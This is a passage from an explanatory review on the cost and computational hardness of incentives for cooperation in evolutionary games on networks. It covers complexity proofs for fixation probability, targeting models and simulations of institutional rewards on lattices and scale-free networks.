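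These ratios become finite because the fine is a share of what the defector earned, so it grows with b. A fixed fine would only lower the effective cost of cooperating, and the star's critical ratio would stay infinite until the fine reached c. Yu and colleagues also find that risk aversion helps cooperation, especially among players with many neighbours, because risk-averse players are less inclined to copy a defector who might be punished. Their equations involve sets of up to four players. They treat punishing as an added cost to cooperators, and calculate how it changes the critical ratio but not how much cooperators spend on it in total.

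## Is the difficulty provable?

The difficulty is partly provable. Computer scientists have proved that, unless a widely held conjecture is false, there is no fast general method for solving several problems a planner might face on a network: calculating the chance that a strategy takes over, calculating the long-run level of cooperation, and finding the best places to support a new behaviour. Most of these proofs don't address how to find the cheapest incentive, but in one model that problem is also provably hard.

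### P, NP, #P and PSPACE

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them as the input grows. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For N = 100 players, a method that takes N³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2^N needs about 10³⁰.

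NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. IST Austria's *What computers won't tell you about ecological and evolutionary dynamics* (2015) compares such a problem to a giant jigsaw puzzle. Placing the pieces may be hard without a guide, but anyone can check the finished puzzle against the picture on the box. An example from networks is vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether guards can be placed at k nodes so that every link has a guard on at least one end. Checking a placement is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to find one on every network.

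#P (pronounced "sharp P") is about counting solutions. Suppose that each worker in a firm can do some of the jobs, and that every job needs a different worker. A computer can quickly find one assignment that fills every job, if any exists. Counting all such assignments is among the hardest problems in #P.

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. Simulating a population with two strategies and no randomness is a typical case. The computer has to store only the N current strategies, but the population may pass through up to 2^N configurations before it repeats one.

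A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. To prove hardness, researchers give a reduction, a quick way to translate a known hard problem into the new one. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in NP are harder than those in P, that those in #P are harder still, and that those in PSPACE are the hardest of the four. Nobody has proved even that P and NP differ, so every hardness result below depends on that belief.

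### The chance of taking over

*The computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics* (Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak, 2016) applied these classes to fixation probability. In its model, a single mutant appears at a random node among residents, and the population then changes by birth-death updating. Links can be one-way. A player's fitness is its payoff, or zero if the payoff is negative. In the most general version, one network determines who plays with whom and another determines whose offspring can replace whom.

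They considered two tasks: telling whether the mutants have any chance of taking over, and approximating that chance.

| Setting | Is there any chance? | How large is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | in P | in P |
| One network for playing and replacing | NP-hard | #P-hard |
| Separate networks for playing and replacing | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The well-mixed case is easy because only the number of mutants matters. With a single network, both tasks are in PSPACE, but Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues did not establish whether they are among the hardest problems in that class.

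They conclude that no simple formula gives the fixation probability for games on networks in general, because evaluating such a formula would be a fast way to calculate it. This explains why researchers have found formulas only for special cases, such as rings and stars, or for weak selection.

### Counting job assignments with an invasion

The #P-hardness proof turns the job-assignment problem into an invasion. Residents always earn zero, so they never reproduce. A mutant earns 1 from each resident it plays with and −1 from each mutant. If a mutant has onward links to two residents, it has positive fitness and eventually turns one of them into a mutant. Its two payoffs then cancel, so its fitness falls to zero and it never reproduces again.

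In an example with three workers and three jobs, workers 1 and 2 can each do job A or job B, and worker 3 can do only job C, so there are two ways to fill all three jobs. The network has a node for every worker and every job. The invasion has to begin at a node that leads to all three workers, and from each worker, branching paths lead to the jobs that worker can do. A mutant at a fork can convert only one of the two nodes ahead, so the invasion reaches at most one job from each worker, at random. Another part of the network later converts the unused branches, but it has no links to the jobs. If workers 1 and 2 both lead to job A, nothing converts job B, and the mutants cannot take over.

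The mutants therefore take over only if the random paths fill every job. Each full assignment has the same probability x of arising and leading to a takeover, so the fixation probability is 2x in this example, and sx if there are s full assignments. To get x, one finds a single full assignment and removes the final links that belong only to other assignments. The fixation probability on this reduced network is x. Dividing the original network's fixation probability by x gives s, so anyone who could approximate fixation probabilities accurately enough could count the full assignments.

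For a network of 20 nodes, "accurately enough" means an error below about 10⁻⁵³, which is more precision than any planner would need. The NP-hardness result matters more in practice. If it is hard to tell whether a probability is zero, no fast method can estimate it to within, for example, 10% of its value on every network, because such an estimate would also show whether the probability is zero.

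When individuals play on one network and replace each other on another, even a crude estimate of the mutants' fixation probability is hard to compute. Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues show that such a population can run a computer program. Four nodes store each true-or-false value, and each instruction has its own node, which reproduces only when the values it depends on are right. The fixation probability is then close to 1 if the program accepts its input and close to 0 if it does not. Telling these two cases apart is PSPACE-hard.

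The difficulty does not depend on players having a fitness of exactly zero. When fitness is an exponential function of payoff, every player can reproduce, and on a connected network the mutants always have some chance. Approximating that chance is still PSPACE-complete with separate networks, because payoffs can be chosen to make the unwanted reproductions so rare that they hardly ever disturb the program.

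None of these proofs covers the donation game. They use games in which players do badly among their own type, whereas cooperators in the donation game do well among theirs. They also use networks with one-way links and assume that payoffs very strongly affect who reproduces. Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues left weak selection as an open problem. The equations for pairs and larger sets of players described in the previous section have since provided polynomial-time methods for many games under weak selection.

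### A prisoner's dilemma that works as a computer

*Complexity of Spatial Games* (Chatterjee, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about cooperation itself, using the weak prisoner's dilemma with a temptation b between 3/2 and 2. As in Nowak and May's model, all players simultaneously copy the highest scorer nearby, but some nodes and links of the grid are missing. There is no randomness, so the starting arrangement determines everything that follows.

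The proof uses small groups of cooperators as signals that travel through a population of defectors. A wire is a chain of triangles, each sharing a corner with the next. A signal is four cooperators, three filling one triangle and the fourth just behind it. The front cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2. The two defectors ahead of it each have one cooperating neighbour and earn b, which is less than 2, so they copy it. The defector behind the signal has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b, which is more than the signal's highest payoff of 3, so the two rear cooperators become defectors. After one round there are again four cooperators, one triangle further along.

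Chatterjee and colleagues also designed junctions that split signals, let them cross, or combine them as logic gates do. A signal that circulates in a loop stores one bit of memory. With these parts, they could build a network for any computation that needs only polynomial memory. The network carries out the computation, and all its cooperators disappear exactly when the computation stops. It is therefore PSPACE-hard to determine whether the population ever reaches a given configuration, or how many cooperators it has on average in the long run.

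Finding the cheapest incentive policy is at least as hard as determining whether cooperation survives without incentives. Suppose an institution wants at least one cooperator to survive in the long run. The cheapest policy costs nothing exactly when cooperation survives unaided. A method that found the cheapest policy on every such network would therefore also answer this question, which is PSPACE-hard.

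Simulating until the pattern repeats can take extremely long, so it doesn't avoid the difficulty. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a family of small networks with 9 + 2k players, whose configuration repeats every 2k rounds. Taking k = 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 gives five networks with 123 players in total. Together, they first return to their starting configuration after 30,030 rounds.

On an infinite grid, there may be no general method, fast or slow, for determining what finally happens. In *Undecidability in the Spatialized Prisoner's Dilemma*, Grim (1995) proved this for players with various strategies for the repeated game. No algorithm can determine, for every finite pattern placed in an infinite population of one strategy, whether a given strategy will spread forever. The signals of Chatterjee and colleagues give a similar result with only cooperators and defectors, on an infinite grid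 with parts missing.

These constructions are fragile because one player who copied the wrong neighbour could destroy a signal or create a false one, and real people often make such mistakes. Chatterjee and colleagues leave open whether other updating rules would permit a fast method. Their theorem also does not apply to a complete grid, and it concerns carefully designed starting arrangements. A hardness proof shows that every fast method must fail on some inputs, but those inputs may be nothing like a village or a fishery.

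### Choosing where to help

An institution with a limited budget may be able to support a new behaviour in only a few places. Brendborg and colleagues' positional Moran process models the choice of where to support it. The institution makes k nodes "active". A mutant has fitness 1 + δ at an active node and 1 anywhere else, and every resident has fitness 1. The process starts with a single mutant at a random node and uses birth-death updating. The task is to choose the k nodes that give the mutants the best chance of taking over.

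Brendborg and colleagues prove that this task is NP-hard by relating it to vertex cover. When δ is extremely large, a mutant at an active node reproduces so often that its type is practically certain to take over. Now suppose that a mutant starts at an inactive node whose neighbours are all active. It succeeds if it reproduces before a neighbour replaces it, and on a regular network the two events are equally likely. If the active nodes form a vertex cover, every inactive node is in this position, and the fixation probability is

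k/n + ½ × (n − k)/n = (n + k)/(2n)

for a network of n nodes. If they do not form a vertex cover, the probability is lower. On a ring of six with three active nodes, alternating nodes form a vertex cover and give 0.75, while three adjacent nodes leave some links uncovered and give 0.69. Anyone who could always find the best k nodes could therefore tell whether a regular network has a vertex cover of size k, which is NP-hard.

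The problem would remain NP-hard even if a computer could instantly look up the exact fixation probability for any set of nodes. The computer would still have too many sets to try one by one, because there are about 18 trillion ways to choose 18 nodes from 50.

No single arrangement of active nodes is best in every case. On a ring of 50 nodes with 18 active and δ = 100, the fixation probability is 0.62 if the active nodes are spaced out and 0.43 if they are adjacent. With such a large advantage, the mutants need to reach only one active node, and spaced nodes are easier to reach. For other values of δ and k, adjacent nodes do better.

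Fitness in this model depends on a player's type and location, not on what its neighbours do. That might describe a subsidy for a new crop whose yield is the same whatever the neighbours plant, but it leaves out the help that cooperators give one another. An institution that rewards cooperators at selected nodes faces the same problem if b and c are negligible compared with the reward. The proof does not cover cases where they are comparable to it. The proof is also about maximising the chance of success with a fixed number of supported nodes, whereas the cost problem is to reach a given level of cooperation with the least total spending.

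### When the second node adds more than the first

When finding the best set is NP-hard, a common alternative is a greedy algorithm. It chooses the single best node, then the node that adds most to it, and so on. A greedy algorithm comes with a guarantee if extra nodes bring diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Formally, a function f of sets of nodes is submodular if

f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T)

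for any two sets S and T. If f also never decreases when nodes are added, the greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

Brendborg and colleagues found that fixation probability is not submodular, even on a network of four nodes that are all linked to one another. With δ = 1/3, the results are:

| Active nodes | Fixation probability | Gain from the last node |
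|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25000 | |
| 1 | 0.27888 | 0.02888 |
| 2 | 0.30784 | 0.02896 |

Let S contain one node and T another. The left side of the inequality is then 2 × 0.27888 = 0.55776, and the right side is 0.30784 + 0.25 = 0.55784, so the inequality fails. Active nodes can reinforce each other, since mutants that are strong at one node can more easily take over and hold the next.

The violation is tiny, and on this network it disappears once δ exceeds about 0.43. The greedy algorithm still performs well here, because all four nodes are equivalent and every pair is equally good. The example only rules out the usual proof that the algorithm performs well everywhere.

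The problem is more manageable at both extremes of δ. When δ is extremely large, finding the best set is still NP-hard, but adding active nodes has diminishing returns. The mutants win as soon as they reach any active node, and until then they have no advantage. In any given course of events, an extra active node therefore helps only if the mutants reach it and would not have reached another. This happens less often the more active nodes there are, so the greedy algorithm has its 63% guarantee on any network with two-way links.

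The polynomial-time method for δ close to zero works because each node's contribution to the fixation probability then doesn't depend on which other nodes are active. The planner chooses the k nodes with the largest contributions. On a ring all the contributions are equal, so the method cannot distinguish adjacent nodes from spaced ones. Brendborg and colleagues also tried it on 110 networks taken from real social and community data, and the sets it chose did poorly when the advantage δ was very large.

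*Maximizing the Probability of Fixation in the Positional Voter Model* (Petsinis, Pavlogiannis and Karras, 2022) studies the same choice under death-birth updating. The institution influences the person about to change behaviour. At a selected node, that person gives neighbours with the new behaviour a weight of 1 + δ instead of 1, so the model resembles a local incentive to adopt. Finding the best nodes is again NP-hard in general and takes polynomial time when δ is close to zero. For very large δ, however, the returns need not diminish, because under plain death-birth updating even a selected person can lose the new behaviour if no neighbour has it. If people can also keep their current behaviour, the returns do diminish and the 63% guarantee holds again.

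### Approximation and later results

Simulation can often replace an exact calculation. About 10,000 runs are enough to estimate a probability near one half to within 0.01, with 95% confidence. A lone mutant's chance of taking over a population of 100 is closer to 0.01, and estimating it with a typical error of 1% of its value takes about a million runs. Simulation is therefore practical as long as each run is short.

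Simulation runs are short for mutants with a constant advantage on a network with two-way links. Chatterjee, Ibsen-Jensen and Nowak (2018), in *Faster Monte-Carlo Algorithms for Fixation Probability of the Moran Process on Undirected Graphs*, saved further time by skipping every step in which an offspring replaces a neighbour of its own type. For 100 nodes with at most four neighbours each, and one mutant with a 10% advantage, their bound implies that one type takes over after an average of at most 11,880 of the remaining steps. Brendborg and colleagues proved that the average run length is also polynomial when only some nodes are active. Runs can take exponentially long on networks with one-way links and in the games that imitate a computer.

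An institution may also be able to choose who adopts a new behaviour first. *Seed Selection in the Heterogeneous Moran Process* (Petsinis, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2024) shows that this choice can be hard even to approximate. In its model, the fitness of both the new and the old behaviour can vary from node to node. On some networks with one-way links, where the new behaviour is at a disadvantage at some nodes, it is NP-hard to tell whether the best k starting nodes would almost certainly succeed or almost certainly fail. If the new behaviour is at least as fit as the old one at every node, adding starting nodes has diminishing returns and the greedy algorithm has its 63% guarantee. Finding the very best set is still NP-hard, but the proof relies on differences in fixation probability that are far too small to matter, around 10⁻⁵² for a network of 20 nodes.

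Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues also asked how hard it is to compute the fixation probability when there is no game and each type has the same fitness everywhere. In 2024, Petsinis and colleagues still described that question as open.

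## In which network models can a planner compute good incentives?

A planner can compute good incentives on any network if players' best choices depend linearly on their neighbours' choices. A planner can also compute the smallest uniform reward if one player's switch to a strategy can only encourage others to follow. Economists have studied the first case, and control engineers have studied the second. Neither group assumes that payoffs have only a weak effect on players' choices.

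### Effort that depends on neighbours' effort

Galeotti, Golub and Goyal (2020), in *Targeting Interventions in Networks*, let each player choose any level of effort a_i, at a cost of a_i²/2. A unit of effort earns a private return s_i, plus an amount that depends on the neighbours' efforts. The best choice is

a_i = s_i + γ Σ_j g_ij a_j,

where g_ij is the strength of the link between i and j. If γ is positive, neighbours' effort makes a player's own effort more worthwhile, as in a joint project. If γ is negative, it makes the player's own effort less worthwhile, as when residents clear snow from a shared street. Provided that γ is not too large in either direction, there is exactly one equilibrium, a set of efforts that nobody wants to change. Finding it means solving one linear equation per player.

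The planner changes the private returns before the players choose. The cost is the sum of the squared changes and must not exceed a budget C. The planner maximises welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs, within that budget. This differs from reaching a given level of cooperation at the lowest cost, and it sometimes conflicts with getting people to contribute. In the snow example, a city with enough money would clear the streets so well that residents did nothing.

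### Two players and two components

Suppose two players share a link of strength 1, γ = 1/4, and their private returns are 3 and 1. Their equilibrium efforts are 3.47 and 1.87. The calculation is easier with the average of the two returns, which is 2, and half their difference, which is 1. Adding the players' equations shows that the average effort is 4/3 of the average return. Subtracting them shows that half the difference in effort is 4/5 of half the difference in returns. The planner can therefore change either the average effort or the difference in effort without affecting the other.

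Every network with two-way links splits in this way. Its matrix of link strengths has N eigenvectors, which are patterns of values across the players. If the private returns follow one of these patterns, the equilibrium efforts follow the same pattern, multiplied by

1/(1 − γλ),

where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue. For two players the patterns are (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 1 and −1. The patterns are perpendicular to one another, so the sum of squared efforts splits into one part per pattern, and so does the cost.

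In the joint-project version, welfare is half the sum of squared efforts. Write α for the square of a pattern's multiplier. If the planner increases that pattern's share of the private returns by a proportion x, the marginal gain in welfare is proportional to (α/2)(1 + x) and the marginal cost to Mx, where M is the value of a slightly larger budget. Setting them equal gives

x = (α/2)/(M − α/2).

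The only unknown is M, which a computer adjusts until the budget is used up. For a network of 100 players, the planner needs 100 such proportions instead of a separate decision for each of the 2^100 configurations.

Patterns with a larger multiplier receive a larger proportional increase. When γ is positive, the largest multiplier belongs to the largest eigenvalue. Its pattern has the same sign for every player and gives most weight to those with many well-connected neighbours. In the two-player example, the best intervention is:

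| Budget | Added to player 1's return | Added to player 2's return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 2.46 | 1.99 |
| 1,000 | 22.85 | 21.86 |

With a small budget, player 1 gets 40% more than player 2 because player 1 already had the higher return. As the budget grows, the planner raises the average without limit but never increases the difference by more than 9/16 of its original size, so the intervention approaches an equal split.

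When γ is negative, the largest multiplier belongs to the smallest eigenvalue, whose pattern gives opposite signs to as many neighbours as possible. Encouraging one player discourages the neighbours, so the planner treats them differently. With γ = −1/4, private returns of 3 and 1 and a budget of 0.1, the planner adds 0.31 to player 1's return and takes 0.07 from player 2's. This example fits two competing firms whose payoffs still add up to half the sum of squared efforts. If efforts cannot be negative, the formula stops applying above a budget of about 0.27, where it gives player 2 a negative effort.

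A planner with a large budget can ignore the initial returns and follow the leading pattern. In the example with positive γ and a budget of 10, an equal split gives only 0.5% less welfare than the optimum. Galeotti and colleagues prove a bound on this loss, but it is loose. In this example, it guarantees that the optimum is less than 1% better only when the budget exceeds about 630. The budget needed also depends on the network. If players form two communities with few links between them, raising effort in both communities has nearly the same multiplier as raising it in one and lowering it in the other. The initial returns then matter unless the budget is very large.

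The planner can use the same linear equations to solve a problem closer to the cost problem, which is to raise total effort by a given amount at the lowest squared cost. The planner should change each player's return in proportion to how much a unit of that return adds to total effort. For three players in a line with γ = 1/4, a unit adds 1.71 if it goes to the middle player and 1.43 if it goes to either end player. The change in the middle player's return should therefore be 20% larger than the change for each of the others.

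### Why the effort model is tractable

Linear best replies are the main reason the planner can compute good incentives, because they reduce the equilibrium to N equations and keep the patterns separate. The squared cost determines the form of the best intervention. If cost were linear in the joint-project game, the planner would spend the whole budget on one player, because welfare rises at an increasing rate as a player's return increases. A computer could find that player by trying each in turn, but the eigenvectors would no longer describe the best intervention. For imitation dynamics, the squared cost also made the cheapest incentive twice the smallest effective one.

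Recent work keeps the linear replies and relaxes other assumptions. *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (2025) lets private returns vary over time and allows infinitely many players. It describes the network by a graphon, a function giving the link strength between any two positions. In each component, the best intervention is still a rescaling of the existing returns. *Low-Rank Graphon Estimation* (2025) covers planners who must estimate the network model from data. The optimal intervention is a single matrix formula with one unknown number, which the budget determines.

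### Two strategies and best replies

*Incentive-Based Control of Asynchronous Best-Response Dynamics on Binary Decision Networks* (Riehl, Ramazi and Cao, 2018) models players with two strategies. One player at a time chooses whichever strategy gives the higher payoff against the neighbours' current choices. The planner offers rewards for one strategy, here cooperation, to get everyone to adopt it.

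Their results on the best reward cover coordination games, in which a strategy becomes more attractive as more neighbours use it. An example is a stag hunt with payoffs R = 4 for mutual cooperation, P = 1 for mutual defection, and S = 0 and T = 2 for a cooperator and a defector who meet. A player with k neighbours, n of whom cooperate, will cooperate if the reward per interaction exceeds

(P − S) − (R − T − S + P) × n/k,

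which is 1 − 3n/k in this game. On a ring of six where everyone defects, a uniform reward must exceed 1 per interaction, or 12 per round for the whole ring. A targeted reward can be much cheaper. If the institution pays one player just over 2 per round, that player cooperates. Each neighbour then has one cooperating neighbour out of two, so it earns 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, and switches without payment. Cooperation spreads around the ring in the same way. Once both of the first player's neighbours cooperate, the institution can stop paying altogether.

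*Control of Asynchronous Imitation Dynamics on Networks* (Riehl, Ramazi and Cao, 2017), a companion paper, gives the general theorem. It applies whenever a player who would choose cooperation would still choose it if more players cooperated. If the planner introduces rewards when the population is at an equilibrium, no cooperator ever switches to defection, and the population reaches the same new equilibrium regardless of the order in which players update.

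The planner can therefore test a reward with a single simulation in which at most N players switch. Raising the reward never reduces the final number of cooperators. Because n and k are whole numbers, some player's choice could change at only finitely many rewards. The planner lists these rewards in order, tests the middle one, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. With 1,000 candidates, the planner needs about ten simulations to find the smallest uniform reward that makes everyone cooperate.

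No comparable result exists for targeted rewards. The planner can try every order in which to reward players, but only on small networks. The 2018 paper proposes a greedy algorithm that repeatedly rewards the player whose switch has the largest cascading effect relative to the reward it needs. In simulations, the total reward was close to the lowest possible. The 2017 paper tests a similar algorithm on players who copy their highest-earning neighbour. On 500 random networks of 20 players, the algorithm needed an average total reward of 0.064, compared with 0.063 for exhaustive search and 0.086 for choosing players at random. Both algorithms did well on small networks, but these results do not guarantee that they will do well on large ones.

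Cao (2023) still described the hardness of the targeted problem as a conjecture in the lecture slides *Control of networked coordination games*. Como, Durand and Fagnani (2020), in *Optimal Targeting in Super-Modular Games*, proved that a closely related problem is NP-complete. Their planner forces as few players as possible to adopt a strategy so that the others follow by best reply. This result, like the hardness of choosing nodes in the positional Moran process, concerns whom to support. For general games without a network, *Cost Minimization for Equilibrium Transition* (2024) finds that the minimum reward for moving players to a better equilibrium is hard even to approximate closely, although some special cases are easy.

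### Where the donation game fits

The donation game is a borderline case in this class because R − T − S + P is exactly zero. Under best replies, every player on every network therefore needs a reward of just over c per interaction. One player's switch to cooperation never leads another to switch, so targeting cannot reduce the total reward needed for full cooperation. Similarly, *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations* (Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi, 2022) shows that a best-replying player's decision to contribute in the public goods game does not depend on what the others do. The planner can compute the answer in both games, but only because best replies remove the network reciprocity that makes incentives on networks interesting.

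In the weak prisoner's dilemma, R − T − S + P is 1 − b, which is negative. Each additional cooperating neighbour makes defection more tempting, so the theorem does not apply. The 2018 paper reports that its algorithm can also work in such anti-coordination games, but the evidence is from simulations. A network that mixes coordinating and anti-coordinating players can have no equilibrium. In Cao's example, one player wants to match the other, who wants to differ, so they switch forever.

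The 2017 paper proves that the theorem also holds when players imitate their highest-earning neighbour, provided that everyone earns more from a neighbour who uses the same strategy. Every prisoner's dilemma violates this condition, because a defector earns more from a cooperator than from another defector.

An incentive that makes one player cooperate can therefore make another defect, and the result can depend on who updates first. For example, let b = 3 and c = 1 on a line of five players, where players 1, 2 and 3 cooperate and players 4 and 5 defect. Player 3 sees player 2 earning 4 and player 4 earning 3, so it copies player 2 and continues to cooperate. If player 5 now becomes a cooperator, player 4's payoff rises to 6, and player 3 copies player 4 and defects.

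Sakhaei and colleagues extended the method to networks that mix imitators and best-repliers, as long as all of them play coordination games. Their greedy algorithm counts how many players each reward would convert. It takes at most on the order of N³ steps and performed about as well as earlier algorithms designed for a single update rule.

### What evolutionary models add

| | Effort model | Best-reply model | Evolutionary models |
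|---|---|---|---|
| Players choose | Any level of effort | One of two strategies | Usually one of two strategies |
| How choices change | Players move straight to equilibrium | Each player adopts its best reply | Successful strategies spread between neighbours |
| Role of chance | None | Only in the order of updates, which does not affect the result | Can eliminate either strategy |
| Planner's aim | Highest welfare within a budget | Full adoption with the smallest rewards | A target level of cooperation at the lowest expected cost |
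| Cost | Squared changes in returns | Sum of the rewards offered | Payments added up over time |

The crucial assumption in the best-reply model is that a player's switch to cooperation can only encourage others to cooperate. Each player then switches at most once after the rewards begin, so the process ends quickly. The prisoner's dilemma that works as a computer needs signals that can pass through the same players repeatedly, which this assumption rules out.

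When players choose best replies, a strategy can also return after everyone has abandoned it, because a large enough reward makes it worth choosing. Sakhaei and colleagues point out that no reward can bring back an abandoned strategy among imitators. In evolutionary models, the last cooperators can also disappear by chance, so the planner must consider the probability of success as well as the reward needed.

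Under weak selection, evolutionary models have some of the effort model's linearity, so a computer can find the smallest effective reward on any network. But to find the expected cost, a planner must also calculate how long cooperators and defectors coexist, which is unnecessary in the other two models.

The model of Aurachman and Punzo combines continuous choices with evolutionary dynamics. In their simulations, separate incentives for each player cost less than one constant incentive for everyone. This is evidence that varying the incentive can save money, but it doesn't show that their scheme is the cheapest possible.

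## What do simulations find when an institution pays cooperators?

When players imitate their neighbours and payoffs strongly affect whom they copy, there is no general formula for the cost of an incentive on a network. Researchers instead choose a few payment schemes, simulate each many times and add up the payments. They found that an institution on a square lattice can save most of its money by paying only cooperators who have a defecting neighbour, and that on scale-free networks a moderate reward can leave fewer cooperators than no reward.

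### Two schemes on a lattice

Han and colleagues simulated the weak prisoner's dilemma, with a temptation of b = 1.8, among 10,000 players on a 100 × 100 lattice with four neighbours each. Half the players, chosen at random, cooperated at first. In each generation, every player copied the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours. Each run lasted 200 generations, followed by 50 more for measurement, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

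The institution adds a reward θ to the score of each cooperator it selects. Under the population scheme, it pays every cooperator whenever the number of cooperators is at or below a threshold. Under the neighbourhood scheme, it pays a cooperator only if at most n_C of its four neighbours cooperate. With n_C = 3, it pays cooperators who have at least one defecting neighbour, and with n_C = 4 it pays all cooperators.

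With a low threshold, cooperation cycles under the population scheme. Rewards raise cooperation above the threshold, the institution stops paying, cooperation falls, and the payments start again. To reach a high level of cooperation, the institution had to keep paying until more than 85% of the population cooperated. This is expensive because the total payment grows with the number of cooperators. At θ = 4.5, a generation costs 22,500 when half the players cooperate and almost 45,000 when nearly all do.

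Well-mixed populations show a similar pattern when selection is strong. Han, Tran-Thanh and colleagues report in *Promoting Cooperation through External Interference* that, for 100 players, the cheapest threshold at which to stop paying rises with the selection intensity. The best threshold is an intermediate number of cooperators when selection is weak, but under strong selection it is best never to stop.

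With n_C = 2 or less, the neighbourhood scheme leads to a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors, and the institution must keep paying in every generation. A cooperator beside a lone defector has three cooperating neighbours, so it gets no reward and copies the defector. With n_C = 3, the population quickly reaches full cooperation, and the cost per generation falls as fewer cooperators have a defecting neighbour. If a single defector remains and θ is 5.5, the institution can remove it by paying everyone, which costs about 55,000 in that generation, or by paying only the defector's four neighbours, which costs 22.

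Han and colleagues also tested pairwise comparison with the Fermi rule, under which players sometimes copy a lower scorer. With noise K = 0.3 and θ = 3, paying all cooperators cost 2.1 million in total, while paying only those with a defecting neighbour cost 220,000. As on the ring of six, cooperators without a defecting neighbour cannot affect the next change under pairwise comparison. The two schemes therefore give every possible change the same probability on any network, and about nine tenths of the money spent paying all cooperators had no effect.

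### Where the thresholds 4b − 3 and 4b − 2 come from

When players copy the highest scorer, the two schemes do affect behaviour differently and need different minimum rewards. Han and colleagues derived both minimums from small arrangements that often remained at the end of their simulations.

Start with one defector among cooperators, and suppose that the institution pays everyone who cooperates. The defector earns 4b. Each of its neighbours has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 + θ, and the cooperators just behind them earn 4 + θ. There are three cases:

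- If θ is above 4b − 3, the defector's neighbours outscore it, and it becomes a cooperator.
- If θ is between 4b − 4 and 4b − 3, the defector outscores its neighbours, but the cooperators behind them score higher still. The neighbours continue to cooperate and the defector continues to defect.
- If θ is below 4b − 4, the defector has the highest score in the area, and its neighbours copy it.

When b = 1.8, the first case requires a reward above 4.2. In the second case, the institution pays indefinitely without making progress. At θ = 4.1, one surviving defector would cost it about 41,000 per generation.

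Now suppose that the institution pays only cooperators with a defecting neighbour. A reward above 4.2 still converts a lone defector, but not two defectors who touch at a corner. Together with two cooperators, they form a square:

| | |
|---|---|
| Defector | Cooperator |
| Cooperator | Defector |

Each defector earns 4b, or 7.2. Each cooperator in the square has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2 + θ, while the paid cooperators outside the square earn 3 + θ. If θ is 5, these scores are 7 and 8. The defectors become cooperators because their highest-scoring neighbours are cooperators earning 8. The cooperators in the square become defectors because their highest-scoring neighbours are the defectors, who earn 7.2. Their neighbours outside the square have no defecting neighbour, so they are unpaid and earn only 4. The next generation has two defectors on the other diagonal, and the square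 keeps switching between the two diagonals, at a cost of 30 per generation.

The cycle ends only if the cooperators in the square score at least as much as the defectors, which requires 2 + θ ≥ 4b, or θ ≥ 5.2 for b = 1.8. Paying every cooperator avoids the problem at a lower reward because the cooperators outside the square then earn 4 + θ, and those inside copy them. Under this update rule, it is therefore useful to reward even cooperators who have no defecting neighbour. Paying every cooperator is cheaper for θ between 4.2 and 5.2, but above 5.2 it is much cheaper to pay only those with a defecting neighbour.

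Further simulations confirmed both thresholds for other values of b and other population sizes, but meeting them does not guarantee cooperation. If cooperators and defectors alternate like the squares of a chessboard, every defector earns 7.2 and every cooperator earns only its reward. With θ = 5.5, all the cooperators then copy defectors, and cooperation disappears in one generation under either scheme. A random start practically never produces this pattern in 10,000 players. A flat reward rules out such failures from every start only if it exceeds 4b, the most a defector can earn on this lattice.

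The thresholds also depend on the update rule. In the noisy simulations, a reward of 3 was enough for full cooperation because random copying breaks up the cycles, although the population took longer to reach it.

### Rewards on scale-free networks

*Exogenous Rewards for Promoting Cooperation in Scale-Free Networks* repeated the comparison on networks that, unlike the lattice, have hubs. These networks had 5,000 players with four neighbours on average. As before, b was 1.8 and players copied the highest scorer. *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?* (Cimpeanu, Santos and Han, 2023) extended the work to the Fermi rule.

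Both papers use two kinds of scale-free network. In the Barabási–Albert model, the usual construction, new players are more likely to link to well-connected ones. Few triangles form, so a player's neighbours are rarely linked to each other. In the Dorogovtsev–Mendes–Samukhin model, each new player links to both ends of a randomly chosen link, which creates a triangle. Hubs have more links, so they are more likely to be at one end of the chosen link. The two models have the same degree distribution and differ mainly in clustering, the tendency of a player's neighbours to be linked to each other.

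The institution can use the population scheme, the neighbourhood scheme or a third scheme based on influence. Under the third scheme, it pays only cooperators whose degree is at least a given fraction of the largest degree.

On the clustered networks, small payments often determine the outcome. Without rewards, defectors are likely to take over if they start in the oldest and best-connected positions. Giving all cooperators even a minimal reward, at any time during their decline, lets the survivors form groups that resist defectors and then spread to the whole population. Paying when more than half the players cooperate raises the cost but adds almost no cooperation. The cheapest neighbourhood schemes also have low thresholds, so they pay cooperators who have few cooperating neighbours.

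On the networks with little clustering, cooperation is already high without rewards, and the remaining defectors are hard to convert. Full cooperation usually requires giving very large rewards to nearly all cooperators. The neighbourhood scheme can achieve it, but only with both a high threshold and a large reward.

A defecting hub with 100 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, earns 90. The hub would copy a cooperator with two neighbours only if that cooperator received a reward of about 90. On the lattice, no defector earns more than 7.2. This difference explains why the rewards needed on networks with little clustering were often orders of magnitude larger than on the lattice.

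### Paying only the hubs

Paying only the hubs rarely worked in simulations on networks with little clustering, even though hubs influence many players. Most cooperating hubs on these networks have already converted the players around them, and the remaining defectors are around poorly connected players, who receive no rewards. On clustered networks, a group around a defecting hub is hard to convert unless the rewards are very large or the institution also pays less connected players.

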